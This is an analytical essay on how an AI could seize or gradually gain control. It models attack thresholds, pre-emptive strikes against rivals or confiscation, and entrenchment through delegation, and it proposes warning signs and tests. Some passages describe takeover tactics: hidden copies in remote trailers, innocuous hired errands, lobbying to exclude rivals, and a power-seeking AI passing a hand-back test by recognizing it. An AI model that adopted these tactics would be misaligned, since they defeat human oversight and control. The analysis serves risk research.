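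Poor foresight can make an AI's estimated chance of winning rise gradually with its share of resources, even if its actual chance jumps at a threshold. Suppose the AI will certainly win if its share is above the threshold and certainly lose if it is below. If it knows that the threshold is 60%, it should attack soon after passing it, because a certain win is worth 80. If it thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, then with 65% of the resources it estimates a 65% chance of winning. Attacking is then worth only 52, so it should stay peaceful. But the learning that makes small steps attractive could also let the AI discover the threshold as it grows, and it would then have reason to attack once it passed that point.

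The example assumes that the AI's share is safe in peacetime. If the AI expected people to take half of what it held, attacking would be better at every share on the gentle curve, and above about 44% on the steep one. An AI that isn't averse to risk may still avoid war. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's argument that people are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that an AI might not be. The AI in the table has no such aversion, but with a 50% share it still stays peaceful because fighting wastes resources.

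Technology also affects whether sudden takeover or gradual entrenchment is more likely. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fast catastrophe requires a series of conditions to all hold. They don't all hold if the AI needs new physical technology, because it has to test its inventions in the real world, and intelligence can't speed up that testing enough. They could all hold if software alone would give the AI decisive power, or if a dangerous system already exists and the AI only needs to get authority to use it.

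### When people notice the growth

An AI that grows visibly may provoke a response before it is strong enough to resist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that rival states would probably have time to notice if AI took months or years to pull ahead, and that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable their nuclear weapons before they realized what was happening. These arguments are about states that use AI. Governments might be slower to act against an AI that did not belong to an enemy, as they have often been slow to unite against a rising power.

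A late limit on an AI's resources may provoke an attack that an earlier limit would have prevented. Suppose people will confiscate everything the AI has if its share reaches 30%. On the steep curve, an attack at that point has a 3% chance of success, so the AI does better to stop growing at 29%. If people instead wait until its share reaches 60%, an AI with 59% could attack first with an 81% chance of success.

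The AI might also try to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could keep copies of itself in secret places, such as a solar-powered trailer in a desert, and hire people for small errands that look innocent on their own. A trailer can preserve a copy but doesn't provide the income of a large business, so until it had its own factories, an AI would probably find it easier to survive in secret than to accumulate much. Christiano's influence-seeking systems grow openly by being useful, which seems a more promising way to acquire resources on a large scale, because people rarely organize against a service they like.

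### When the AI fears a rival

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would want to share the world with as few others as possible, ideally none, because a rival could take resources from it or destroy it. People might build a rival at any time, so the AI would face a deadline it didn't control, which might push it to act before it was ready.

Striking early removes this source of uncertainty only if the strike works. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, model a contest between the first powerful AI and the next one. The leader wins if

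attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the rival is behind. Suppose the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and its rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence. The rival is ready on day 18, so the attack fails. Allowing for some uncertainty about each figure, they put the leader's chance of ending up alone at about 0.3%. If the attack took 6 days and the rival was 60 days behind, the leader would almost certainly win. An AI that didn't know how far behind its rival was might have no idea which situation it was in. The model also leaves out the possibility that people detect and disable the attacker.

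The lagging AI has a motive to move early too. Sotala argues that an AI with competitors should act when its chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. He imagines many weak AIs rebelling even though they expect that they will probably fail, because they think a stronger system would leave them no chance if they waited. These failures could kill a great many people, but they would also warn the survivors.

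An AI could keep rivals out without attacking anyone, for example by lobbying for safety rules that no newcomer could meet and leaving governments to enforce them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a coalition of superintelligences would also want to exclude new members, since it would have to share with them. An AI that fears rivals therefore has reason to strike early mainly when a rival is close and the law is too slow to stop it.

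### Entrenchment without a power-seeking AI

People may lose control even if no AI is trying to take it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control to include cases where people passively give it up. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could cause enough disruption for people to lose control even without any AI gaining it.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition causes much of the gradual shift toward AI control. Suppose firms where a person approves every major decision make up half of an economy and grow by 3% a year, while firms that let AI decide make up the other half and grow by 8%. After 30 years, the firms with human approval make up only 19% of the economy, even though no AI pursued anything beyond its assigned work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and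 AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants make users more productive but distort users' values, important work could drift away from what people want.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar process in politics. Officials find human deliberation slow and delegate more decisions to AI. People gradually lose the ability to judge or contest those decisions, and although they can still vote, voting no longer changes much.

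Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that the convincing versions of this story either involve AIs with bad goals or leave a small group of people in power. In the example of the two kinds of firms, people may still own the ones that AI runs. They could have AI invest their profits, and governments could tax them. Davidson guesses that if developers had learned to give AI the goals they intend, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from badly aligned AI. He adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond.

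The dispute is largely about whether owners would keep real control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so the example fits Davidson's prediction at least as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, sides with Kulveit and colleagues. He expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power, even to AIs that serve their users and developers well.

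Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organize against changes they dislike, and fear alone can alter events, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail bring the failure about by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects the process to branch, reverse or erupt into conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect firms and countries that resist to fall behind those that don't. This is plausible if each acts alone, but much less so if they can agree on common rules. Davidson thinks they could agree, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI.

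If people lose control by delegating too much, the AI's foresight hardly matters. People lose control this way because they fail to see where their choices lead, even though each of them may be right that handing over one more decision does no harm.

### What people would see on each path

| Path | Likelier when | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover attempt | A small lead is decisive and the AI knows how much it needs, or it fears a rival or confiscation | Few until late, except hidden copies, unexplained use of computers, or failed attempts by weaker AIs |
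| Entrenchment by a power-seeking AI | Its holdings are safe, people respond slowly, and it can't predict who would win a fight | Steady growth, and reluctance to give back functions that protect it |
| Entrenchment through delegation | Competition penalizes human oversight | Steady growth, with an AI that gives functions back if asked and people who can't afford to ask |

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become. These figures would probably rise on both slow paths, so we can't use them to tell whether an AI is seeking power. Tracking them might also fail to detect an AI that needed only software to attack. For sudden risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development, and for slow ones, a network of regulators that share data about different sectors.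 Even close monitoring may fail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have already given up their authority.

A more direct check would be to take a function back for a week and see whether people can still do it. The AI's response would also give evidence about its motives. An AI that only wants to do its job should hand over the payroll and its own security logs equally readily. If it gives up the payroll but keeps finding reasons to hold on to the logs, it may be protecting itself. However, a power-seeking AI that recognized the test might hand over both.
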